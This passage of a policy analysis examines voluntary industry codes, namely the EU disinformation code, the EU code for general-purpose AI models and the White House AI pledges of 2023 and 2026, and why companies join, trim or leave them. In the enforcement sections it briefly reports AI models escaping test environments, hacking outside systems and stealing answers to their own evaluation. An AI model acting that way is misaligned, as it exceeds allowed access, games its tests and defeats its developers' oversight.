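| Fake accounts and manipulation | 1.9 | −11% |
| Political advertising | 2.2 | −55% |

Companies dropped more than half of the measures in the two parts of the code with the worst reports. Political advertising doesn't follow this pattern, but the companies' bans on political ads explain why. It is harder to explain why companies kept nearly all of the measures on fake accounts, even though the 2023 reports lacked figures for 94% of those that called for figures. Platforms may want to remove fake accounts for commercial reasons, in which case keeping the promise takes little extra effort.

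Politics may also have played a part. A new US administration that opposed European regulation of American platforms had just taken office, and on 7 January Meta had announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. But Meta cut the least, and one would expect it to have cut the most if politics had been the main cause. The code's procedure also makes the timing less suspicious, because it called for companies to submit any revisions together with their request for legal recognition.

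The count is limited because it gives trivial and important measures the same weight, and because a company that drops a promise may continue the practice. TikTok, for instance, said it would try to keep publishing figures on how it enforced its advertising ban.

TikTok also said it would honour the fact-checking measures it kept only if similar platforms did the same. Meta said it would keep reviewing whether its fact-checking measures still applied. If Meta leaves that part of the code, TikTok could cite its condition to follow. Democracy Reporting International's *DRI Statement on Platforms Reducing Commitments Ahead of Strengthened Code of Conduct* warned that Europe's whole fact-checking system could collapse, since many fact-checkers depend on platform funding.

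Despite the cuts, the Commission and a board of national regulators endorsed the code's promotion on 13 February 2025, three weeks after the new documents appeared (Hermanns, 2025, *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*). The text had hardly changed since 2022 and the number of signatories had grown from 34 to 42, so someone who read only the code and its list of signatories would have thought it stronger than before.

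### Compliance among those that stayed

Even before the cuts, the four remaining companies had only partly complied. In the 2023 reports, 49% of the relevant measures lacked some of the descriptive information that the code required, and 58% lacked some of the required figures. Some answers did not address the question. When asked about tools for media literacy and critical thinking, Instagram described a campaign that taught young people about privacy settings and screen time. TikTok reported that fake accounts made up 0.0067% of its monthly users, while Meta estimated about 5% for its own platforms. The signatories also missed the deadline for producing indicators of whether the code was reducing disinformation.

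Mündges and Park acknowledge that they graded companies' reports, not their conduct. A company could do good work and describe it badly, or the reverse. The European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, tried to examine both the reports and the conduct. *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025) assessed the observatory's evidence on eight commitments for the first half of 2024. Two reviewers graded each service's reports, and 91 experts in 25 countries answered a survey about how well the companies' efforts worked in practice.

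Four companies were graded on their reporting for eight commitments. Of the 32 grades, four were high, 16 were partial and 12 were low. Microsoft received a low grade on all eight commitments, though Botan and Meyer say this result should be considered alongside the particular risks of its services. Google earned high grades for its work with fact-checkers, and TikTok for media literacy and data access.

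The experts' opinions sometimes contradicted the reporting grades. They rated TikTok's support for researchers as poor, despite its high grade for reporting on data access, and Meta's as excellent, although Meta had only partial or low grades in that area. Good reporting was evidently not a reliable sign of good cooperation, so auditors who rely heavily on documents may reward the wrong companies.

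A narrower study, *Accountability in name only* (Botan, 2026), used answers gathered in February 2025 from 41 fact-checkers in 21 European countries. Together they assessed 50 agreements, 36 of them with Facebook or Instagram. They generally rated cooperation with Meta and Google as good or fair and cooperation with TikTok as poor or very poor. Their main complaint was that they rarely learned whether their work had any effect, such as a warning label on a post or a reduction in its audience. One called Meta's programme outstanding but said that yearly contracts made it hard to keep a team together.

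The sample is too small to represent any country, and only four of the agreements were with TikTok. The survey also appears to be part of the one Botan and Meyer used, so the two studies should not count as independent confirmation. They even disagree in places. Google's work with fact-checkers received a high grade in the 2025 assessment but a partial one in the 2026 study, perhaps because the later study covered more reports or because grading on the scale relies heavily on judgement.

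All three studies find partial compliance with large gaps, as one would expect when breaking a commitment has little consequence. They cover the period before audits began in July 2025, so they can't show whether audits have since made companies keep the smaller number of commitments that remain.

### Whether the code was ever voluntary

Some critics think the code was too strong. *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), a report by the House Judiciary Committee's Republican majority staff, argues that the Commission used "voluntary" codes to make platforms suppress lawful speech. It relies on internal documents that the committee subpoenaed from technology companies.

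The committee's best-known exhibit is an email from June 2023 in which Google employees wrote that they didn't "really have a choice" and that the Commission strongly influenced the agendas. The committee also counts more than 90 meetings of the code's subgroups between late 2022 and 2024. According to notes of a 2021 meeting with TikTok, Commission officials described the codes as a way to fill a "regulatory gap" until the EU could pass binding law.

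Vander Maelen and Griffin, scholars without the committee's political aims, make a milder version of the argument. They ask whether a code is really voluntary if refusing to join can count against a company in an investigation. They note that policymakers got companies to agree to the earlier codes by threatening tougher regulation. They also see advantages in legal pressure, since critics had called those codes toothless.

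Companies seem to have reduced their commitments easily, which suggests the code was not compulsory in practice. Twitter left, the other four dropped 264 of their 845 subscriptions, and the Commission still endorsed the code afterwards. The clearest example is Google, whose employees wrote the email a few weeks after Twitter showed that companies could leave. The committee itself describes them as discussing attendance at subgroup meetings. Eighteen months later, Google gave up every measure on fact-checking and political advertising.

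But the law seems to have put some pressure on companies, since Meta ended fact-checking in the United States while keeping nearly all of its fact-checking measures in the EU. Botan attributes the difference to the Digital Services Act. Overall, the evidence suggests that companies felt obliged to remain members and attend meetings, but had much more freedom over what they promised.

The complaint has become more persuasive since the code gained legal standing. Democracy Reporting International reads the Act as now requiring a platform that declines a commitment to show that its alternative reduces the risk at least as well. The Commission's head of enforcement told platforms much the same about the Commission's election guidelines, which were also officially voluntary. If the Commission applies that test strictly, a company can use a different method only if it is at least as effective.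 That would prevent cuts like those of January 2025, and it would also make "voluntary" a rather misleading description of the code.

Whether such pressure is acceptable depends partly on what a code covers. In December 2022, Commission staff asked signatories of the disinformation code why an American documentary about vaccines was still on their platforms, and YouTube replied that it had removed the film. Even people who think the film was harmful may not want officials to settle such questions through private correspondence without court review. Vander Maelen and Griffin raised the same concern about lawful but controversial content in 2023. The concern is weaker for much of the EU code for AI models, which covers testing and securing a product, because pressing a company to run a safety test doesn't determine what the public may watch or read.

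## The EU code for general-purpose AI models

The EU wrote its law on AI models before the code, whereas the disinformation code existed for years before any law backed it. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the Commission published the code of practice on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the Act's duties on general-purpose models began. The Commission has deliberately given signatories a reason to stay by promising them simpler supervision and telling companies outside the code to expect more questions.

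### What the law requires of everyone

Article 53 of the Act applies to every "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning a company that puts one on the EU market under its own name. As a rule of thumb, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for providers, a model counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and can generate language, images or video. Providers must keep technical documentation for regulators, explain the model's abilities and limits to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release a model under a free, open-source licence can usually skip the documentation, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary.

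Article 55 adds duties for the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the first threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and misuse. These duties also apply to open-source models.

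The code's chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53. The third chapter, on safety and security, corresponds to Article 55 and matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Under it, a company sends its safety framework and a report on its model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers.

Article 56, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 56*, governs the code and calls for codes to cover "at least" the duties in Articles 53 and 55. It originally also let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union". The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that EU lawmakers deleted that power in an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026)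 explains that they did so because codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, and so don't need formal approval. Such a presumption would require regulators to treat a company that follows the code as obeying the Act unless they could show otherwise. Without it, a signatory can cite the code as evidence, but the Commission may still conclude that the company broke the law.

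The Commission kept a different power, to impose common rules on how to meet the duties if a code is unfinished or inadequate. It can't do this now, because it and a board of national representatives have judged this code adequate. The condition concerns what the code covers and doesn't mention how many companies follow it, so if half the signatories left, the Commission would probably have to enforce Articles 53 and 55 against each of them separately.

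### What a signature changes

The table compares signatories with outsiders, mainly using the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing the code. The last column shows which term of the cost model each difference corresponds to. In the model, a is an outsider's paperwork, p_out and f_out are the chance and cost of legal trouble, and r is lost reputation and business.

| | Signatory | Outsider | Part of the cost model |
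|---|---|---|---|
| Proving compliance | Can rely on the code | Must report its own measures and explain why they are adequate, for instance through a gap analysis | a |
| Focus of supervision | Whether the company follows the code | Whether the company's own methods meet the Act | a |
| Information requests | No increase | Possibly more | a |
| Requests to test the model | No increase | Possibly more, throughout the model's life | a and p_out |
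| Incomplete compliance at first | The AI Office assumes good faith | No such promise | p_out |
| Fines | The Commission may count the company's commitments in its favour | No such benefit | f_out |
| Standing | "Increased trust" from the Commission and others | No such benefit | r |

A gap analysis compares a non-signatory's practices with the code's requirements. It probably costs a large developer very little compared with training a model. Requests to test the model may deter companies more, because officials could find a problem that the company had missed or hoped to fix quietly.

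This extra scrutiny isn't certain. The Commission says only that companies outside the code "may" receive more requests, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. Its guidelines also aren't legally binding. Officials could therefore treat signatories and non-signatories alike without breaking any promise, and a company deciding whether to leave has to guess what they will do.

The promise of good faith protected signatories less than it seems, because the Commission applies it, in its FAQ on the guidelines, to the first year, from August 2025 to August 2026, when the AI Office had no power to fine anyone. The Commission's two FAQs also differ slightly. Under one, the AI Office "will not" treat a signatory's incomplete compliance as a breach, while under the other it "will not necessarily" do so.

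The reduction in fines could be worth more. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). *EU Commission* (2025), a summary of the guidelines by the law firm Orrick, describes adherence to the code as a possible mitigating factor. According to the guidelines, as quoted by PYMNTS, the AI Office may "favourably take into account" a company's commitments.

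Suppose a company has a turnover of €40 billion, so its maximum fine is €1.2 billion, and it thinks it has a 2% chance of paying that. Its expected fine is €24 million. If signing the code would cut the fine by a quarter, it would lower the expected fine by €6 million. The other €18 million doesn't deter the company from leaving, because signatories face it too. The reduction is worth most to companies that expect to break the law and nothing to those that are sure they obey it. This benefit could therefore encourage adverse selection, though the saved paperwork also appeals to careful companies.

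Companies can easily leave the code. The Commission's FAQ on signing states that "a signatory may withdraw their signature to the Code at any time", and it mentions no notice period or duty to give reasons. There is no deadline for signing, so a company that left could presumably sign again. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any new version. A company that didn't sign the new version would probably attract less attention than one that withdrew.

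How much a company would save by leaving the code depends on how firmly the AI Office enforces the Act. Suppose complying with the code costs 10, of which 8 is for work the Act requires anyway. If the company expects firm enforcement, leaving saves it only 2. It would then have to spend 3 on paperwork and answering questions as a non-member, so it stays. It also complies with the code as long as the expected penalty for breaking it is above 2.

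A signatory that expects weak enforcement could leave and avoid all 10, but it could also stay and ignore the code. Its expected penalty for staying would be perhaps 1, less than the 3 it would face as an outsider. Weak enforcement of this code should therefore lead more signatories to ignore it than to leave.

### Companies that signed in part or not at all

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers, that some of its measures went far beyond the Act, and that it would hold back AI development in Europe.

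Meta's complaint about uncertainty has a reasonable argument behind it, although a company that stays out also faces uncertainty, because it has to persuade regulators that its own methods are good enough. A signatory takes on detailed commitments and the AI Office checks whether it keeps them, but the company gets no presumption of conformity. If some commitments exceed the law, a signatory can get into trouble for breaking promises that a non-signatory never made. Complying may also have been harder for Meta than for companies that keep their models on their own servers, because Meta let anyone download its main models at the time, which makes it harder to monitor how people use them. Kaplan also used his statement to criticize European regulation publicly, and Meta may have seen a political benefit in doing so.

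xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter, said that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions were overreach. The cost model can explain this choice, because a company can find one chapter cheaper than staying out of it and another more expensive. Article 55 involves the most intrusive supervision, including tests of the model, so that is where a signature probably saves the most trouble.

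None of the leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, appears on the European Commission's list of signatories, and it isn't clear why. The Act applies to them whenever they offer a model in the EU, including as a download, but they may have less to lose by staying out of the code. A company that earns little in Europe loses little revenue if the Commission bars it from the market, and the Commission may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European assets. The Commission also can't recall copies of a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* also notes that very large models with downloadable weights, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, complicate enforcement.

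Meta did sign a separate EU code in 2026, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, which the Commission and the national board have also judged adequate. It signed the section for companies that build generative systems. According to the European Commission, 266 organisations had signed at least one of the code's two sections by 18 November, including Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and many small firms, but not xAI.

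Meta may have signed the labelling code but refused the code for general-purpose models because the labelling code was easier to comply with. It covers a narrow technical task, and Meta already labelled AI-generated images on its platforms. Better legal protection seems a less likely reason, because EU lawmakers described both codes as having limited legal effect. Timing may also have mattered, since fines were more than a year away when Meta refused the code for models, whereas regulators could enforce the labelling duties as soon as they took effect on 2 August 2026. Meta has also stayed in the disinformation code, so it seems to judge each code separately.

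### Critics on both sides

Some critics think the drafters conceded too much. In March 2025, politicians who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. Their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) objected that the draft made it "entirely voluntary" for companies with the most advanced models to assess and reduce various risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They said the negotiators had never intended this.

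The letter concerned a draft, but descriptions of the range of risks still differ. The Next Web lists four that Commission guidance names: biological attacks, loss of control of a model, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) adds threats to fundamental rights. If the code demands less than the Act on fundamental rights, a signatory could follow the code fully and still break the law.

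The law firm Paul, Weiss says the final code gives less detail about what a company's framework for assessing systemic risk should contain, and relies more on general principles. The firm suggests that the Commission may hope companies will settle the details among themselves. In the cost model, vaguer commitments attract signatories because they are easier to keep, but breaches are harder to prove. Companies that want to comply may also not know how much is enough.

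Meta and xAI make the opposite complaint, that the code goes further than the law. Article 56 allows this, since codes are meant to cover "at least" the legal duties. The extra commitments are optional for signatories, because they can leave the code. The complaint is more convincing for companies that haven't signed, because the code becomes the standard for them too if the AI Office treats every difference in a gap analysis as a failure. The Commission mentions a gap analysis only as an example and accepts other adequate methods, so much depends on how officials use it.

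Both complaints can be right, because they concern different parts of the code. For frontier safety, the complaint that the code is too weak seems more important. xAI disliked much of the code but still signed the safety chapter, which suggests that the safety commitments were not especially burdensome.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, impose fines, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. If a company that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU had to stay out of that market for a year, it would lose sales worth nearly seven times the maximum fine. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

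Officials intend to use these formal powers only when talking to companies is not enough. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as their first choice. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, and the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets businesses that build on a model report its provider for breaking Articles 53 to 55. Both channels make officials more likely to catch a violation, whether or not the company has signed the code.

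The AI Office is small for this work. The Next Web reported in the summer of 2026 that the unit responsible for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 people. Virkkunen said the AI safety unit had more than 40 of the office's more than 140 staff, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. These counts probably cover different groups, so adding them together would be a mistake. In May, five members of the European Parliament warned that the office's resources did not match its tasks. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

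Staffing affects how strongly companies are deterred from leaving the code, because closer scrutiny of outsiders takes more work. Suppose that supervising a signatory takes two people and supervising an outsider takes four. Ten signatories would then occupy 20 of the unit's 36 people. If all ten left, the unit would need 40 and could no longer examine every outsider as closely as the Commission has warned.

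The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that officials wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and the Commission can fine a company that ignores both.

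The requests followed several hacking incidents involving AI models. Two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to their own evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during testing. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, also mentions hacking incidents involving Meta's models.

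OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the full code but still received formal questions. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that the Commission was already in talks with them on 31 July. In October Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog's summary of Euronews reporting, adds that officials had found the two companies' voluntary documents insufficient. The topics Virkkunen listed match those of the August requests, so she may have been describing the same letters.

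It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act's duties apply to models that a company has placed on the market, which can include some that it uses only internally, but a model still being tested may not count. If it doesn't, no law covers this kind of accident, and any promise in the code about models in testing applies only while the company remains a signatory.

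### Whether outsiders have faced closer scrutiny

If more than 30 companies received copyright requests, at least two of them had not signed the code, because the longer version of the Commission's signatory list has only 29 companies, counting xAI. But Virkkunen said the Commission had written to developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions, and signatories can also fail to do these things.

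The safety requests provide slightly better evidence that cooperation helps. Virkkunen said the Commission had not sent them to every provider, because it had already been in close dialogue with some. Signing the code probably makes such dialogue easier. But she did not name the recipients, and Meta did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether it was one of them. To find out whether staying out of the code attracts scrutiny, a researcher would need to know which companies received requests and compare companies that hadn't signed with signatories that had similar models and records. A list of recipients alone wouldn't be enough, since a hacking incident would bring questions to any company, whether or not it had signed.

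Signatories do not always cooperate fully either. The AI Office and its outside evaluators had trouble getting access to some frontier models in 2026, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web. If officials can't readily test a signatory's model, the warning that non-signatories will face more requests for access is a weaker deterrent.

No major developer has publicly withdrawn from the code. The only visible change is that eight little-known companies have disappeared from the Commission's list without explanation. The consequences of leaving may partly explain why the large signatories have stayed, but they have also had little reason to leave, since they faced no fines in the first year and have faced only questions since then. They will have more reason to reconsider in 2027, when the Act's duties start to apply to older models and the AI Office is due to review the code.

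## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

A company that leaves the EU code for AI models still has to obey the AI Act. The United States has no comparable federal law, and its government has relied on pledges instead. President Biden's White House obtained one set in 2023, and President Trump's White House obtained another in 2026.

### The eight commitments of 2023

Seven companies signed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024.

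The companies promised to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, using both their own staff and outside experts, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. The two security commitments were to protect unreleased model weights and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other four commitments, on public trust, were to develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models could and couldn't do, study harms such as discrimination, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

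In July the White House limited the commitments to models more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. For the September group, it limited them to models more powerful than each company's own best, so they could still apply to a company far behind the leaders.

The White House created no system for monitoring the commitments and no penalty for breaking them. It said only that it would "remind these companies of their responsibilities" and act to keep Americans safe. The companies said they intended to keep their promises until regulations on the same subjects took effect, and the reference site Longterm Wiki, summarizing the September announcement, also describes the pledges as interim measures. When Apple signed, the White House (2024) called them "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". No federal regulation replaced them. Trump revoked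 Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. The pledges remained in place, but the officials who had promised to remind companies of them had left.

### What companies could show by the end of 2024

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani used the wording of the pledge to turn its eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. One indicator was whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, such as an employee who might steal a model. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what each company had published about itself by 31 December 2024. They gave a company a point for an indicator only if they found enough evidence.

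The two scorers agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team discussed the rest. Scorers who guessed would have agreed about half the time, so 76% is decent but not impressive. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the pledge's vague wording. For instance, it is hard to say what a company must do to show that it is "advancing privacy".

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple came last at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores also varied greatly between commitments.

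| Commitment | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Testing for dangers | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed tests covering every risk the pledge listed |
| Sharing information | All 16 belonged to a suitable forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared information with the government |
| Securing model weights | Average score 17%, with 11 companies at zero |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | Average score 34%, with eight companies at zero |
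| Marking AI-generated content | Average score 92%, or 84% among the eight companies that make sound or image models |
| Public reporting | All 16 described their models' capabilities |
| Research on harms to society | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Tackling major social problems | No company showed that it supported efforts to help citizens understand AI |

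Wang and colleagues give the average score for weight security as 17% in their summary but 22.9% in their results. The lower figure must be right. Eleven companies scored zero and the other five scored at most two thirds, so the average can't be higher than 21%.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. Secrecy may explain low scores on other commitments besides weight security, because companies had promised to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting. Other scores may be too high, because the researchers excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, and gave credit for helpful steps even when a company also undermined them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect. The pledge also suited some signatories badly, because several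 of them mostly don't develop models and so had few weights to protect.

Wang and colleagues describe a one-year check by the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, which reached similar conclusions from different evidence. She asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. She found progress on testing and watermarking but less on sharing information and public reporting. Her evidence also came from the companies, so doubt remains about what they did in practice.

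The scores also come from a single date, so they can't show what the pledge caused. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for example, but a company trying to sell a model would do that without the pledge.

Early signatories and Frontier Model Forum members both scored higher, but these are almost the same finding, because all six forum members signed in July 2023. The July group averaged 69% and the September group 45%, while forum members averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the forum, scored 37%, below the September average. One company is very little evidence, but its score does not support the idea that signing early improved conduct. The forum may have helped, since it publishes technical guidance on meeting such commitments. Its members were also among the largest developers, with more staff to write documentation and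 more models to document.

### Voluntary testing before release

Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that partly reversed his earlier approach. According to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), the order aimed to promote innovation and reduce burdensome regulation while protecting computer systems and American technology. PPC Land reported that it also set up a voluntary review of what it called "covered frontier models". Companies can let the government test a model up to 30 days before public release. Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to take part.

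Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the policy but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, 2026). The new version is weaker in that companies can decline Trump's review, whereas Biden's order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results.

The government has classified the thresholds that determine which models qualify, and it has not published the framework. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed list of dangerous abilities could help people who want to misuse a model. But when a company releases a model without review, outsiders can't tell whether the company avoided the tests or the model fell below the thresholds. A company therefore risks little damage to its reputation by not taking part.

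Smaller developers have objected to the arrangement. A month's delay could hurt a company with a single product more than it hurts Google, and a developer can't easily plan for a threshold it isn't allowed to see.

### The accord of September 2026

The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence largely wrote it themselves, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was the main author. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a state dinner the week before. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and then circulated a draft, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support.

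Trump signed it on 29 September together with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the wording, under the document's other title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company agreed to four "layers of controls and audits":

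- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should also stop models from hacking systems.
- An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
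- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The promise about hacking responds to the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic alone had reported four cases by then. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards.

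None of these terms deals with withdrawal, so a company can leave without giving notice, explaining itself, waiting or facing a penalty. There is also no penalty for breaking a promise, and the signatories did not name any auditors, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out. The companies did write that they were committed to the controls whether or not a law ever required them, which is a firmer commitment than in 2023, when they tied their promises to the arrival of regulation.

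A company's absence from the accord is a poor guide to how much it does about safety. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. Both companies had signed in 2023 and were among the six highest scorers in the study by Wang and colleagues. Nvidia, which signed both pledges, scored 50%. Two weeks after the accord, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made proposals of his own (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

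### The deadlines announced in December

The accord had no dates until 3 December 2026, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force. The White House then announced what they had agreed, which *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

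These dates are an improvement because anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor and published a roadmap. But the order of the steps is awkward, because a company has to hire its auditor a month before its standards are due, and the directors may review compliance on the day the standards take effect. They could hardly have an auditor's findings by then, and auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so the first board meetings will probably discuss plans more than results.

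If each company sets its own minimum standard, an auditor could truthfully report that a company meets its standard even if that standard is too low. The regular meetings between companies may produce a common standard, but companies that expect to be audited against it will have a reason to keep it low.

### How the two pledges compare

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Seven companies at first, eventually 16 | Six companies |
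| Main subject | What companies test, protect, publish and research | Who checks a company's controls |
| Deadlines | None | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Check on compliance | None | An auditor that the company hires, and a board committee |
| What companies must publish | Capabilities, limitations and safety evaluations | A roadmap for technical controls |
| Penalty for breaking a promise | None | None |
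| Terms for leaving | None | None |

Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges be precise, suit the companies that sign them and let the public verify the results. The accord is more precise than the 2023 pledges about organisation. "Hire an external auditor by 31 December" leaves much less room for argument than "advance privacy". But the accord is less precise about models. The signatories did not agree on a level of danger at which they would stop training a model or decline to release it, and "robust" controls could mean almost anything. In 2023 companies at least promised particular practices, such as rewards for people who report flaws.

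The accord suits its signatories better, since they are fewer and more alike. It also provides for much better private checking, because an auditor with access to a company's systems can see things that four researchers reading websites can't. But the auditor reports to the board, and the companies did not promise to publish the findings. Anyone repeating the 2025 study for the accord could count teams, auditors and committees, but might find nothing about whether the controls work.

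Secrecy also weakens the penalty for breaking the accord. Suppose complying costs a company 10 and leaving costs it 8. An auditor has a 60% chance of finding a breach, and the public then has a 20% chance of hearing about it, which would cost the company 50. The expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.2 × 50 = 6, less than the cost of complying or leaving, so the company stays and breaks its promise. If auditors had to publish their findings, the expected penalty would rise to 0.6 × 50 = 30, and the company would leave, because leaving would still cost less than complying. Publication would therefore secure compliance only if leaving also cost more than 10. The example leaves out the directors, who could penalize managers for a breach without any publicity, for instance by dismissing them.

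A company that left the 2023 pledge would have faced little more than some bad publicity, but it had no reason to leave because nobody was checking compliance. Leaving the 2026 accord could hurt a company more, even though companies outside it face no extra paperwork or legal risk. Trump signed it personally, and a company that left might lose favour with an administration that buys AI services and controls exports of advanced chips. This may be the accord's strongest deterrent, but it is unreliable because it depends on one person's reaction, which may have little to do with safety. It could also disappear with a change of president, as the Biden administration's reminders did.

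### The argument over a voluntary pact

On the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology, said the United States was ahead of China, and argued that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models. Johnson said that rapid technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas in an earlier House report on AI, as Duball reported.

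These are fair warnings about badly written laws, but they don't show that the duties have to be voluntary. If models are too complex for officials to inspect, a law could require companies to hire qualified auditors, which is roughly what the companies have now promised to do. Legislators can also put the basic duty in a law and leave the technical details to a document that experts update, as the EU has done with its code for AI models.

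The companies' best argument for the accord is that they could agree on it quickly. Zuckerberg said the aim was to give the public and customers confidence that the technology works as intended. He called the accord "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*, 2026). Congress was at an impasse and several models had already escaped from tests, so a modest promise that companies could act on within months had some value. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, said companies need room to innovate in safety as well as in capabilities (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

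One signatory, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, also called the accord only a start and said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Trump's adviser David Sacks, according to Basu, treated it more as if the work were finished, and declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

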